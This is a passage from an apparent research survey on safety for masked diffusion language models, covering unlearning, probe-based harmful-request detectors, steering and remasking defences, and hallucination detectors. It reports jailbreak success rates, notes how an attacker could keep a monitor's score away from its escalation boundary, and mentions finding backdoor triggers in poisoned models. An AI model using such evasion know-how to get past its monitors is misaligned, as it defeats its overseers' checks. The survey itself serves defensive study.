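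With τ = 1, LLaDA's retained score falls to 0.511, while Dream shows no such drop. LLaDA may still have its knowledge of the retained authors, however. Lee and colleagues also measured the average probability of each correct token when other parts of the true answer are visible, and for retained authors this rose from 0.330 to 0.485. One explanation for the lower score is that LLaDA learned to decline questions about authors in general. When asked about a forgotten author's book, it replied that it had no specific information. A refusal shares few words with the reference answer, so it lowers ROUGE-L whether or not the knowledge remains.

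The type of failure also changes with τ. At τ = 0, LLaDA answers questions about forgotten authors with broken text or nothing. Its median perplexity on the forgotten answers rises from 2.6 to 25,452, so it gives the right token almost the same probability as any other in its vocabulary. At τ = 1, the median is 16, and the replies are fluent but often wrong. For example, the model gave one birth date as October 26, 1951 instead of June 9, 1951. That reply still contains the correct year and would score 0.75 on word-level ROUGE-L. Broken text, however, shows anyone who asks which people the developer tried to remove.

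RWKU tests facts about real people that the models learned in pre-training. Lee and colleagues unlearned ten people, one at a time, without any retained examples. The table shows ROUGE-L on rephrased questions designed to get around unlearning, and on questions about related people whom the model should still remember.

| Method | LLaDA, forgotten | LLaDA, related | Dream, forgotten | Dream, related |
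|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.469 | 0.372 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.080 | 0.198 | 0.368 | 0.257 |
| WGA | 0.087 | 0.210 | 0.253 | 0.202 |
| DPO | 0.076 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.308 |
| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.015 | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.252 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.072 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.318 |

Here τ = 1 gives better preservation on both models, unlike on TOFU. MDU with τ = 0 forgets the most, but on LLaDA it also lowers the score for related people by about 40%. This resembles the damage to neighbouring concepts in image models. Researchers could test the comparison on RWKU by measuring how much the response states for related people overlap with those for the target before unlearning, then checking whether more overlap predicts more damage.

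Unlearning is less effective on Dream. At τ = 0, Dream keeps almost half of its original score on the rephrased questions, and it scores higher on them than on the plain ones (0.218 against 0.152). Unlearning also damages some unrelated knowledge. On TOFU's questions about real authors, Dream's score falls from 0.680 to 0.547 at τ = 0, although LLaDA's stays about the same. Lee and colleagues unlearned all 20 TOFU authors together and started afresh for each RWKU person, so neither benchmark tests the successive requests that caused so much damage in image models.

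### The prompt's influence on different tokens

The difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions also shows where in a reply the model uses the prompt. Lee and colleagues distinguish in-context tokens, which the model can copy from the prompt, from stored-knowledge tokens, which it has to recall, and structural tokens. If the question asks for the first book by Hina Ameen, one of the invented authors, and the reply is "Hina Ameen's maiden book was 'Manual of Mineralogy'", the name is in-context, "was" is structural, and the title is stored knowledge.

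For each kind of token, they averaged the KL divergence between the two predictions over the forgotten questions, before and after unlearning.

| Token type | Before | After MDU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 5.20 | 5.01 | −4% |
| Structural | 2.42 | 2.45 | +1% |
| Stored-knowledge | 2.67 | 2.12 | −21% |

Copied names have the largest gap because the model has no access to them without the prompt. In the runs Lee and colleagues plot, structural words have a small gap throughout, and the gap rises again late in generation, when the model fills in stored facts. MDU reduces the gap mainly for the tokens it is meant to change. But if training had fully reached a τ = 1 target, the gap would be zero for every token, so the prompt still considerably influences all three kinds of token.

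This gap could serve as a probe for stored knowledge. Measuring it takes two passes of the denoiser and requires no classifier or training labels. In the three-word example, the prompted prediction (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the unprompted one (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) have a KL divergence of 1.15. An auditor could compute this divergence at every masked position and look for peaks. Lee and colleagues cite image studies that use guidance signals in a similar way to detect memorised pictures.

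The raw gap isn't enough to identify stored knowledge. In the table's averages, stored-knowledge tokens score only slightly higher than structural ones before unlearning, and copied tokens score about twice as high as either. An auditor could exclude tokens that appear in the prompt and replace the fully masked prompt with the same question about a person who doesn't exist. Both passes would then include a question that indicates what kind of answer to give, so the remaining difference would come mostly from the model's stored knowledge of the person.

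A large gap can also come from a confident mistake. If the prompted prediction were (0.02, 0.95, 0.03), the divergence would still be 0.49. When the auditor knows the correct answer, a better score is

log p(correct token | question) − log p(correct token | control question)

With the original unprompted prediction as the control, the log ratio is log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50 for the model that answers correctly and log(0.02/0.20) = −2.30 for the model that is confidently wrong.

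The gap is least useful for auditing MDU itself. MDU with τ = 1 trains the model's prompted predictions to match its unprompted ones on the forgotten questions, so a small gap on those questions shows only that training worked. The gap would be a more independent test on new wordings and reversed questions, or on a model unlearned with a different method. Like any test of outputs, it can also miss a fact that remains in the hidden states.

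### Recovery tests for text

Lee and colleagues measured the unlearned models' answers and token probabilities. Their only recovery test of the kind that exposed hidden concepts in image models was RWKU's rephrased questions. They did not probe hidden states after unlearning or retrain the models to see whether facts return.

Completing an unfinished image has a close counterpart in text, in which the original model would generate part of a reply and the unlearned model would fill in the rest. The original model's part must not contain the fact. It should also come from a real sampler, because MDU's training used only randomly masked replies. The auditor should try several samplers and repeat each question many times.

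A relearning test would fine-tune the unlearned model on 5 of the 20 forgotten authors and then ask about the other 15. The new training data contains nothing about those 15, so any correct details beyond chance probably come from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Because TOFU's authors are invented, training the original LLaDA on only the remaining 180 produces a control model that never saw the forgotten 20. If both models then train on the same 5 authors and only the unlearned one recovers facts about the other 15, unlearning had suppressed those facts without removing them.

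To test hidden states, a researcher could train a probe on retained authors to predict the country of birth from the response state at the masked position where the country belongs. The researcher would then test the probe only on forgotten authors, so it couldn't have learned their countries from its labels. It could still guess from an author's name, which often suggests a country, so the model that never saw these authors provides the baseline. With only 20 authors, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the experiment would need several different sets of forgotten authors. Since LLaDA retrieves facts in its early layers, at the visible name, the researcher should probe those states too.

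## Detecting harmful requests from hidden states

Unlearning works on facts that a developer can list in advance, but most harmful requests draw on knowledge that also has harmless uses. Developers therefore try to detect these requests and have the model refuse them. Before a masked text diffusion model generates a word, they can examine its hidden states for both the prompt and the response. The response states exist from the first pass, even though every reply token is still masked.

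### ReFuse

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, built a detector called ReFuse that uses both. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt alone and average the final-layer hidden states over the prompt positions.
2. Run the model on the prompt followed by 256 masks and average the final-layer states over the masked positions.
3. Give each average to its own linear probe, which outputs a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.
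4. Combine the prompt score p_P and the response score p_R, and refuse if the result reaches a threshold τ:

s = λ · p_P + (1 − λ) · p_R

Suppose λ = 0.6 and τ = 0.45, and a user sends a disguised version of the request for help forging a signature. The prompt probe gives it 0.30 and the response probe 0.90, so s = 0.6 · 0.30 + 0.4 · 0.90 = 0.54, and the system returns a fixed refusal. The prompt probe alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have let the request through. Now suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process, and the scores are 0.10 and 0.70. Then s = 0.34 and the model answers, whereas a rule that refuses whenever either probe exceeds 0.5 would have refused. (All these values are invented.)

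The second pass is the first denoising step, which the model has to run anyway, so ReFuse adds one pass over the prompt to a generation of 128 steps. Hazimeh and colleagues also tried taking both averages from the masked pass. Average attack success on LLaDA rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%, but the detector refused 11% of ordinary science questions. The prompt probe did worse when masks followed the prompt, because even a reply made up only of masks changes the prompt's hidden states.

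The training data consists of 2,048 requests, half of them plainly harmful and taken from WildJailbreak, a collection of safety training prompts. The harmless half comes equally from WildJailbreak and from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. None of the training requests is a jailbreak, so the attack results below show how well the probes generalise. The response probe was trained on states from the first 16 denoising steps, although ReFuse applies it only before the first token appears. Probes trained at a single step often did much worse at other steps, and training on the 16 steps together worked best at the fully masked start.

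### Results on three models

Hazimeh and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B on plain harmful requests and eight sets of jailbreaks. An attack succeeds if the detector does not flag it and an automatic judge finds that the model complied. The table gives percentages for LLaDA-8B. PAIR and ReNeLLM are jailbreak sets from work on autoregressive models, and DIJA targets masked models. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

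| Test set | No defence | Prompt probe | Response probe | Either probe | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, attack success | 13.89 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| PAIR, attack success | 100.00 | 1.67 | 30.00 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| ReNeLLM, attack success | 100.00 | 23.33 | 39.44 | 18.89 | 14.44 |
| DIJA, attack success | 97.14 | 63.43 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 8.57 |
| Average attack success, all nine sets | 63.29 | 11.27 | 11.58 | 3.74 | 3.31 |
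| Science, maths and coding questions, refused | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| XSTest, refused | 12.22 | 12.22 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 15.56 |

The two probes have nearly the same average but fail on different attacks, so combining them helps a lot. Adding the response probe lowers the average by 7.96 points, but (63.43 − 8.57)/9 = 6.10 of those points come from one set, DIJA. A service that rarely receives attacks made for masked models would gain less.

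ReFuse also stopped some attacks that neither probe stopped alone. A weighted average of two scores can't exceed the larger score, so ReFuse's threshold τ is probably lower than the cut-off for the separate probes. Part of ReFuse's advantage over the either-probe rule may therefore come from a lower threshold.

On LLaDA-1.5, average attack success fell from 61.05% to 12.34% with the prompt probe and 3.99% with ReFuse. Probes trained on one LLaDA model also worked on the other. Those trained on LLaDA cut attack success on LLaDA-1.5 to 2.62%, lower than LLaDA-1.5's own probes did. A developer might therefore not need new probes after light preference training.

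The results are weakest for Dream. Its average attack success rate fell from 44.27% to 20.33% with the prompt probe and 13.23% with ReFuse, but ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded 87.22% of the time. A written safety reminder around the user's request did about as well as ReFuse on average (13.86%) and held ReNeLLM to 8.89%, although it hardly helped against DIJA. Yet Dream's probes had the best scores on ordinary data. On a test split of about 205 requests, the prompt probe made two mistakes and the response probe four, compared with seven and eight on LLaDA. High accuracy on plain requests was therefore a poor guide to performance on jailbreaks. It also leaves few errors for choosing λ and τ, which Hazimeh and colleagues set on a validation split of about the same size.

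Reply length also affected safety. Without a defence, plain harmful requests to LLaDA succeeded 1% of the time with 64-token replies and 31% of the time with 512-token replies. With ReFuse, they succeeded less than 2% of the time at every length, but DIJA's success rate rose from 1% to 17% as replies got longer. The probes were trained on 256 masks, so longer replies also gave them less familiar input.

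The main tests use attackers who know nothing about the detector. When an automated attacker received ReFuse's score after each attempt, it succeeded on 11% of its harmful goals within nine rounds. Hazimeh and colleagues didn't test attackers who have the weights and can optimise a prompt against the probes directly.

### False alarms

ReFuse refused 28 of 180 XSTest prompts on LLaDA, compared with 22 for the undefended model. Four of the six additional refusals were for questions about historical events. On Dream, ReFuse raised the refusal rate from 28% to 33%.

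The 0.74% refusal rate for ordinary questions corresponds to 4 of 540 prompts, and all 4 were science questions. Even at this low rate, most refusals could be mistaken if harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and ReFuse catches 97% of these, then out of 100,000 requests it would refuse 97 harmful ones and about 740 harmless ones, so only 12% of its refusals would be correct. Sending flagged requests to a slower check might therefore be better than refusing them outright.

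### A planned reply or the prompt by another route

Before the first token appears, masked positions can get content only by attending to the prompt, so by the final layer their states can indicate what the user asked for. The prompt and the number of masks completely determine these states, so they are identical in every run. If a model refuses a request in 12 of 20 runs, a probe on these states could at best estimate the refusal rate, not predict which runs will refuse.

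The response probe therefore can't use information that isn't in the prompt, but it may receive that information in a more useful form. The model may already be forming a harmful reply, and the probe may be detecting it. Early answer convergence makes this plausible. Alternatively, attention may have only copied the prompt's topic into the reply positions, in which case the probe is detecting that topic.

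Hazimeh and colleagues grouped the response probe's scores by what the model eventually did:

| Request and outcome | Number | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered | 698 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| Harmless, refused | 22 | 0.26 | 0.008 |
| Harmful, refused | 710 | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| Harmful, complied | 1,575 | 0.81 | 0.998 |

The probe mostly tracks harmfulness rather than an upcoming refusal, since its median score is low for harmless requests that the model refuses and high for harmful requests that it answers. The medians don't show whether the probe detects a harmful plan or a harmful prompt, because the two occur together in the last row. Harmful requests also score higher on average when the model refuses them than when it answers. Refusal may contribute to the score, or blatant requests may be easier both to detect and to refuse.

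The success on DIJA also doesn't settle whether the model has a plan for its response. The prompt average covers the attacker's tokens, so an unusual prompt can push it far from the training data. The response average always covers the same row of masks, which could make it more stable even if the model has no plan.

Without a defence, Dream complied with every ReNeLLM attack, and the response probe stopped none of them. This is evidence against the masked positions containing a plan that the probe could detect, because it should then have caught at least a few attacks. The plan may form later in Dream, whose topic and sentiment features grow only near the end of generation, or the probe may have learned a direction that doesn't work for these prompts.

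A better test would change the planned reply while keeping the harmful content. A researcher could take a harmful request and ask the model only to count its words:

| Prompt | Expected reply | Score if the probe follows the prompt's content | Score if it follows the planned reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful text or a refusal | High | High |
| Harmful request, count its words | A number | High | Low |
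| Harmless request | Helpful text | Low | Low |
| Harmless request, count its words | A number | Low | Low |

The researcher would use the existing probe without retraining it, and discard prompts where the model refuses to count. The last row shows whether the counting instruction itself changes the score. If harmful requests score 0.95 normally and 0.90 in the counting version, the probe is responding to the prompt. If the counting version scores 0.10, the probe may well be responding to the model's planned answer, but the model might also have judged the whole prompt harmless.

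A researcher could separate those two explanations by removing the probe's direction from each response state and recomputing the token scores. ReFuse uses final-layer states, which the model only converts into token scores. The probe's signal is part of the planned reply if removing its direction shifts probability away from harmful words, but not if the predicted words change no more than they do after removing a random direction.

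Masking words in the prompt would show what the score depends on. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a version of this method for finding hidden triggers in poisoned LLaDA models. The method masks one prompt token at a time, leaves the partly filled reply unchanged, and measures how the predictions at masked positions change. The trigger's influence was strongest in the early steps and fell as the reply filled in. The same procedure could measure how p_R changes. If masking one alarming word lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.10 while the request stays clearly harmful, the probe is relying on vocabulary.

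### Signals from later steps

ReFuse decides before generation starts, so it misses anything that changes afterwards. In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) extracted internal states related to refusal at every generation step, producing a curve they call the SRI signal. The curve can show refusal forming, weakening or recovering even when the text doesn't. In harmful outputs they found "incomplete internal recovery", in which the refusal signal only partly returns and the model never refuses in words.

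Their detector, SRI Guard, uses this signal. It generalised to attacks it had not been trained on, with less than a hundredth of the computing overhead of existing defences. They also compared diffusion sampling with left-to-right sampling and concluded that the sampling strategy strongly affects safety, separately from what the model has learned. LLaDA's sharp sensitivity to reply length is consistent with this. According to He, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* similarly treats diffusion as a protection that an attacker's context can undo.

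Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D^2-Monitor*, measured how much the extra steps help an ordinary probe. They averaged the hidden states over all positions at each step and trained probes on WildGuardMix, which contains 86,800 labelled prompts, many of them adversarial. On LLaDA-8B, a linear probe that used only the last step reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, averaged over the two classes) of 86.6. Averaging over all steps raised this to 87.6. On LLaDA-1.5, averaging lowered it from 87.9 to 87.4. They didn't test a probe at the first step, so it is unclear whether later steps add anything to a reading like ReFuse's.

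The steps were more useful for predicting the probe's mistakes. Liu, Chen and colleagues counted the "hesitation" steps in each run, where the probe's score came close to its decision boundary. F1 was about 30 points lower for requests with the most hesitation steps than for those with the fewest. Their monitor runs the linear probe on every request and passes those with many hesitation steps to a larger probe. This raised F1 on LLaDA-8B to 89.5. Between 64% and 88% of the requests it passed on were adversarial, compared with 47% of the dataset. An attacker could try to avoid the larger probe by writing requests that keep the linear probe's score on the wrong side of the boundary and far from it.

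Llama Guard, a one-billion-parameter classifier that takes only text as input, did about as well as the monitor, scoring 89.9 after fine-tuning on the same data. On real user prompts from a different dataset, it scored 80.4 and the best version of the monitor scored 75.3. The monitor's advantage is that it has less than 0.05% as many parameters.

### Steering and remasking

A detector can also trigger a repair instead of a refusal. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, combine three components:

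- A gate measures how harmful the current state looks. It uses a contrastive direction between harmful and harmless prompts, computed from the response states while the reply is fully masked.
- A steering direction pushes masked positions towards refusal. To find it, Lee, Han and Kim keep the request fixed, mask a refusal and a harmful reply in the same places, and subtract the average states at the masked positions. They average the result over four mask rates from 0.3 to 0.8.
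- A linear probe checks the first block of 32 tokens once it is complete. If the probe detects harm, the system hides that block and 80% of the prompt, then generates again.

At each step, the average state over the revealed reply tokens gives a score s_t along the gate's direction. The steering strength is proportional to

g_t = (s_t − τ) / δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

With τ = 7, their setting for LLaDA, and an illustrative δ of 4, a score of 9 gives half strength and a score below 7 gives none. This resembles Zhou and colleagues' adaptive schedule, but it responds to each run instead of following a fixed timetable.

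The steering direction is relevant to the question about ReFuse because it shows that masked positions can represent what kind of reply is forming, at least once some of its words are visible. The prompt is identical in both halves of each pair, so differences at the masked positions must come from the visible part of the reply.

Lee, Han and Kim also found that LLaDA's states moved only weakly along a harmful direction early in the first block and more strongly later. They measured single tokens against a fixed direction. ReFuse averages 256 positions and trains a probe on the result, which can detect much smaller differences. This may explain why ReFuse already works before the first token.

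The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The average covers DIJA and two attacks that change only the prompt text. The reminder is the same kind of written instruction that did well on Dream in the ReFuse experiments.

| Defence | LLaDA, average | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, average | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 85.5 | 18.5 | 35.8 |
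| Safety reminder | 50.7 | 88.4 | 15.8 | 35.5 |
| Steering and remasking | 22.7 | 63.4 | 17.3 | 36.0 |

The method roughly halves attack success on LLaDA but barely changes it on Dream. *DiffuGuard*, a defence that changes the remasking rule because early tokens strongly influence the rest of the reply, left attack success at 33.5% on LLaDA and raised it to 42.2% on Dream. With ReFuse, DIJA attacks succeeded 8.57% of the time on LLaDA, far below the 63.4% here. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the size of the gap suggests that refusing outright stops these attacks more reliably than trying to repair the reply.

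Most of the defense's effect on DIJA comes from hiding text. Without detection, which remasking depends on, the attack succeeded 84.0% of the time, close to the 85.5% for the undefended model. It succeeded 73.5% of the time without steering and 82.0% without hiding the prompt. Steering therefore has little effect here until the system has removed the harmful context. The prompt may keep restoring the harmful content, which fits Shnaidman and colleagues' finding that LLaDA's refusal direction works mainly through prompt positions.

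Checking earlier also lowered attack success, from 76% when the check came at the end of the reply to 59.3% when it came a quarter of the way through. Checking after every block lowered it further, to 52.6%, but increased the additional computation from 19.5% to 39.4%.

When the share of hidden prompt tokens rose from 60% to 100%, attack success fell from 77.9% to 26.5%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0%. But refusal counts miss irrelevant answers, which a model may give when a harmless question is hidden. Researchers should also measure how often the regenerated reply still answers the question.

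### Cautions from autoregressive models

Researchers have tested harmfulness probes much more thoroughly on autoregressive models, and the results are less encouraging. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but often collapsed on other datasets. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model that was converted into Dream, one probe detected only 10.5% of the harmful requests in a new set. A classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the training datasets.

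To find out what the probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 99.5% of the original requests correctly but only 20.6% of the harmless versions, and flagged the rest as harmful. When they also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96%, which shows that the probe was relying heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

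ReFuse has some protection against this because half of its harmless training examples come from the same collection as the harmful ones. It also does much better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a detector of phrasing alone should. But Hazimeh and colleagues didn't compare it with a word-count classifier or test it on harmful requests with the harmful content replaced. Both tests are easy to run, and running the second on p_P and p_R separately would show whether the response states depend less on phrasing.

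Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words appear in harmful and harmless prompts. For four models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text. On a second benchmark, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. There the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of everyday instructions. A detector can thus seem to have few false alarms because its test set contains few harmless prompts that sound harmful.

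Thresholds also transferred badly. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second benchmark. ReFuse's λ and τ come from one small validation split, so anyone using it on different traffic should retune them. The probes' directions transferred better, keeping almost all their accuracy on later versions of the same models, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

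A model may also comply with a request that a probe correctly scores as harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of these versions. At the last token of the request, the original probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

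The signal weakened at the end of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. In the versions whose refusals had weakened, the separation there between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size, and the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. In the versions whose refusals had not weakened, 87% of the separation remained. A developer who probed only the end of the template could wrongly conclude that the model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

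Masked models may behave similarly. Response positions resemble the end of the template because the model computes its answer there. ReFuse's response probe might therefore lose accuracy after fine-tuning while its prompt probe remains reliable. The successful transfer between LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 doesn't test this, because the two models refuse plain harmful requests at similar rates. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning LLaDA on harmless instructions until its refusals weaken, then applying both probes without changing their weights or the threshold. If only the response score drifts, a developer who fine-tunes the model would have to retrain that probe to keep ReFuse's protection against attacks like DIJA.

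## Reading the intermediate predictions

Probes like ReFuse's need labelled examples, and they may learn how people phrase harmful requests instead of what makes the requests harmful. A person can read a denoiser's predictions without training a probe. At each denoising step, an image model predicts a finished picture, and a masked text model predicts likely words for every hidden position.

### The predicted clean image as a safety signal

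Most current image models denoise a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. The formula for the predicted clean image also works for latents, so at every step it gives an estimate of the clean latent, ẑ_0, from the noisy latent and the predicted noise.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use this estimate to check an image while the model is still generating it. They expand ẑ_0 into a picture with the model's own decoder, then score the picture with a nudity detector and a general moderation tool. The unsafe score is a weighted average of the two results:

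s_t = λ · s_nudity + (1 − λ) · s_moderation

The estimate is a better input than the noisy latent because moderation tools are designed for clean pictures. When a_t is 0.2, for example, the noisy latent is the clean latent multiplied by 0.45 plus noise multiplied by 0.89.

Decoding a picture and calling an outside service at every check is slow. Han and Lee therefore train a small network to predict s_t directly from ẑ_0 and the step number. It learns from the moderation tools' scores, so it will probably repeat their mistakes.

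The score then helps train a second small network. Every few steps, this network outputs a strength between 0 and 1 for pushing the noise prediction away from unsafe content. The push affects only the parts of the prediction that the user's prompt and an explicitly unsafe prompt shift in the same direction, and it is based on the smaller of the two shifts. If the user's prompt shifts a value by 0.3 and the unsafe prompt shifts it by 0.5, the method can subtract a multiple of 0.3. Han and Lee report that the method produces safer images than existing methods on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, with little loss of quality.

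Other detectors use different intermediate quantities. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) runs a small classifier on the predicted noise and stops generation if the classifier flags it. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses U-Net activations from early steps, because changing the prompt after those steps leaves much of the image unchanged.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed *FlowGuard* as a single detector for many image models, whose latents differ in shape and scale. Each model gets its own linear decoder, which turns the noisy latent into a rough 128 × 128 picture and can be trained on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images. A filter then removes fine detail, which noise obscures most, and one classifier scores the result for every model. Training starts with clean images and gradually adds noisier ones. Across nine models,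 FlowGuard's F1 score was over 30% higher than that of existing methods, and its decoder took 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 for the standard one. Ordinary image classifiers did little better than chance on the same unfinished pictures.

FlowGuard works on the noisy latent without computing ẑ_0, so it relies on the faint information about the image that remains in the noisy latent. A masked token retains no information about the original token, so of the two approaches, only Han and Lee's has a direct counterpart in masked text.

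### From a predicted picture to predicted words

The text counterpart of a predicted image is the list of word probabilities at each masked position. It is more informative than the image in one respect. When the noise leaves open whether an image will show a pig or a bunny, a denoiser trained on squared error predicts a blend of the two. A text denoiser can assign 0.5 to "pig" and 0.5 to "bunny", so both possibilities stay readable. However, the lists for different positions don't show which words belong together.

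Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in *CreditDecoding* that masked models frequently predict the correct token several steps before they are confident enough to reveal it. A monitor could therefore fill every mask with the model's top prediction and pass the result to a text safety classifier, much as Han and Lee pass predicted images to moderation tools. Showing that the predictions help would require the monitor to flag harmful replies earlier than the same classifier does when given only the revealed words.

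Most research on these predictions has looked for false answers instead. Guo and Tan, in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared text diffusion models with autoregressive ones of matching architecture, size and pre-trained weights, and found that the diffusion models made up false content more often. Detectors usually summarise each list of probabilities by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(word) · log p(word)

If three cities have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.90. If they have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11. Entropy does not depend on which city is the likely one, so a confident prediction has the same entropy whether it is right or wrong.

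### Detectors based on entropy

*TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first detector of false answers that uses the whole denoising process. The detector treats the process as a sequence of actions and learns which parts of the entropy record best separate true answers from false ones.

Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DynHD*, argue that TraceDet dilutes the signal by including every token, even the end-of-text markers after a short answer. DynHD drops these markers and records, at each step, the average entropy of the remaining tokens, the highest entropy, and the average of the few highest. A small network, trained only on true answers, predicts from the question how these values should change over the run. The detector measures how far the actual values depart from the predicted ones. In true answers entropy tends to fall steadily, while in false ones it often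 stalls or rises again near the end.

Leaving the markers in lowers DynHD's average AUROC on LLaDA from about 84% to 75%, while weighting all denoising steps equally lowers it by less than two points.

Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use a formula that needs no training. It adds up the entropy of each token at the step where the sampler reveals it, giving later steps more weight:

TRE = Σ (t/T) · (total entropy of the tokens revealed at step t)

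Here t counts up from 1 to the last step T. Suppose a four-step run reveals "The" at step 1 with entropy 0.05, "in" at step 2 with entropy 0.10, and a city name at step 4 with entropy 1.20. The score is 0.25 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 0.10 + 1 · 1.20 = 1.26, and nearly all of it comes from the city name.

Weng and colleagues liken the strong late signal to image diffusion, where the last steps add detail. A simpler explanation is that confidence-based samplers leave the words the model is least sure of until last. Giving later steps more weight also adds little. In tests on LLaDA, scoring each token only when it was revealed gave an average AUROC of 82%, compared with 70% for scoring all tokens. Weighting the steps equally still gave almost 82%. The model's uncertainty about the words it chose matters most. Because the score is a sum, it also grows with the number of revealed words, so researchers should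 check whether false answers in their data are longer than true ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *DeMTS* to preserve differences between tokens that a single average would hide. In some false answers, for instance, entropy falls at most positions but stays high at a few. The same position can hold a name in one reply and a comma in another, so DeMTS learns to group positions with similar roles, using their entropy, the model's internal vectors and their place in the reply. It then tracks how the groups change and affect one another over the run.

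### Detectors based on attention and hidden states

*TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the tokens at four points in the run, connecting two tokens if one attends strongly enough to the other. Each token carries a compressed copy of its final-layer hidden state. A network passes information along the connections and updates a memory for each token from one point to the next.

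Following the run over time helped only slightly. TDGNet reached an average AUROC of 68% on LLaDA, and a similar method that used a single graph from the middle of the run reached 66%. Removing the connections lowered TDGNet's scores to between 40% and 49%, which is below chance. This suggests that the reduced network trained badly, so the result isn't good evidence that hidden states lack information about false answers. TDGNet was more useful for finding which words in an answer were false, scoring 87% and 85% on two datasets, compared with 69% and 71% for entropy.

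Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *HIVE*, use hidden states directly:

1. Record the hidden states from the last eight denoiser passes at every layer, for the last token of the answer and up to 16 tokens that have just changed.
2. Compress each state to 64 numbers.
3. Select the 16 most informative combinations of step and layer.
4. Give these to a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B, along with the question and the finished answer, and train it to judge whether the answer is false.

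This design let Zhao and colleagues run a control in which they trained the same language model to judge answers from the text alone. Adding the hidden states raised its AUROC by an average of 3.15 points (range 1.73 to 4.60) across two diffusion models and three datasets. Most of HIVE's performance therefore comes from a capable model reading the question and answer. For Dream on one dataset of trivia questions, a probe on the selected hidden states scored about 85%, the text-only judge 89% and the full system 92%.

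On LLaDA, with questions that require combining several facts, the trained system had an AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 89.2% for a judge trained without the hidden states. Removing the hidden states from the system after training lowered its AUROC to 85.7%, but this test overstates their importance because the system had been trained with them.

### How well the detectors work

The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over datasets. TraceDet, DynHD, TRE and DeMTS use TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), with 64 and 128 denoising steps. TDGNet adds arithmetic problems, and HIVE replaces the multiple-choice questions with search-engine questions. The baseline is the best of the methods in the same comparison that use only finished answers, sometimes several to the same question. The last column gives the average for detectors trained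 on one dataset and tested on another.

| Detector | Main signal | LLaDA | Dream | Baseline, LLaDA | Baseline, Dream | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceDet | Entropy | 72.0 | 80.8 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| DynHD | Entropy | 84.2 | 84.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 72.9 |
| TRE | Entropy at revelation | 82.7 | 81.1 | 60.1 | 66.5 | No training |
| DeMTS | Entropy and internal vectors | 87.3 | 87.4 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
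| TDGNet | Attention | 68 | 73 | 65 | 69 | 57 |
| HIVE | Hidden states and answer text | 89.1 | 90.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 83.1 |

Entropy detectors beat their baselines by a large margin partly because the baselines are weak. None of those comparisons includes a language model trained to judge answers, and HIVE's text-only judge scored higher than any of the baselines, though on somewhat different data. A developer choosing a detector should first test how well such a judge does.

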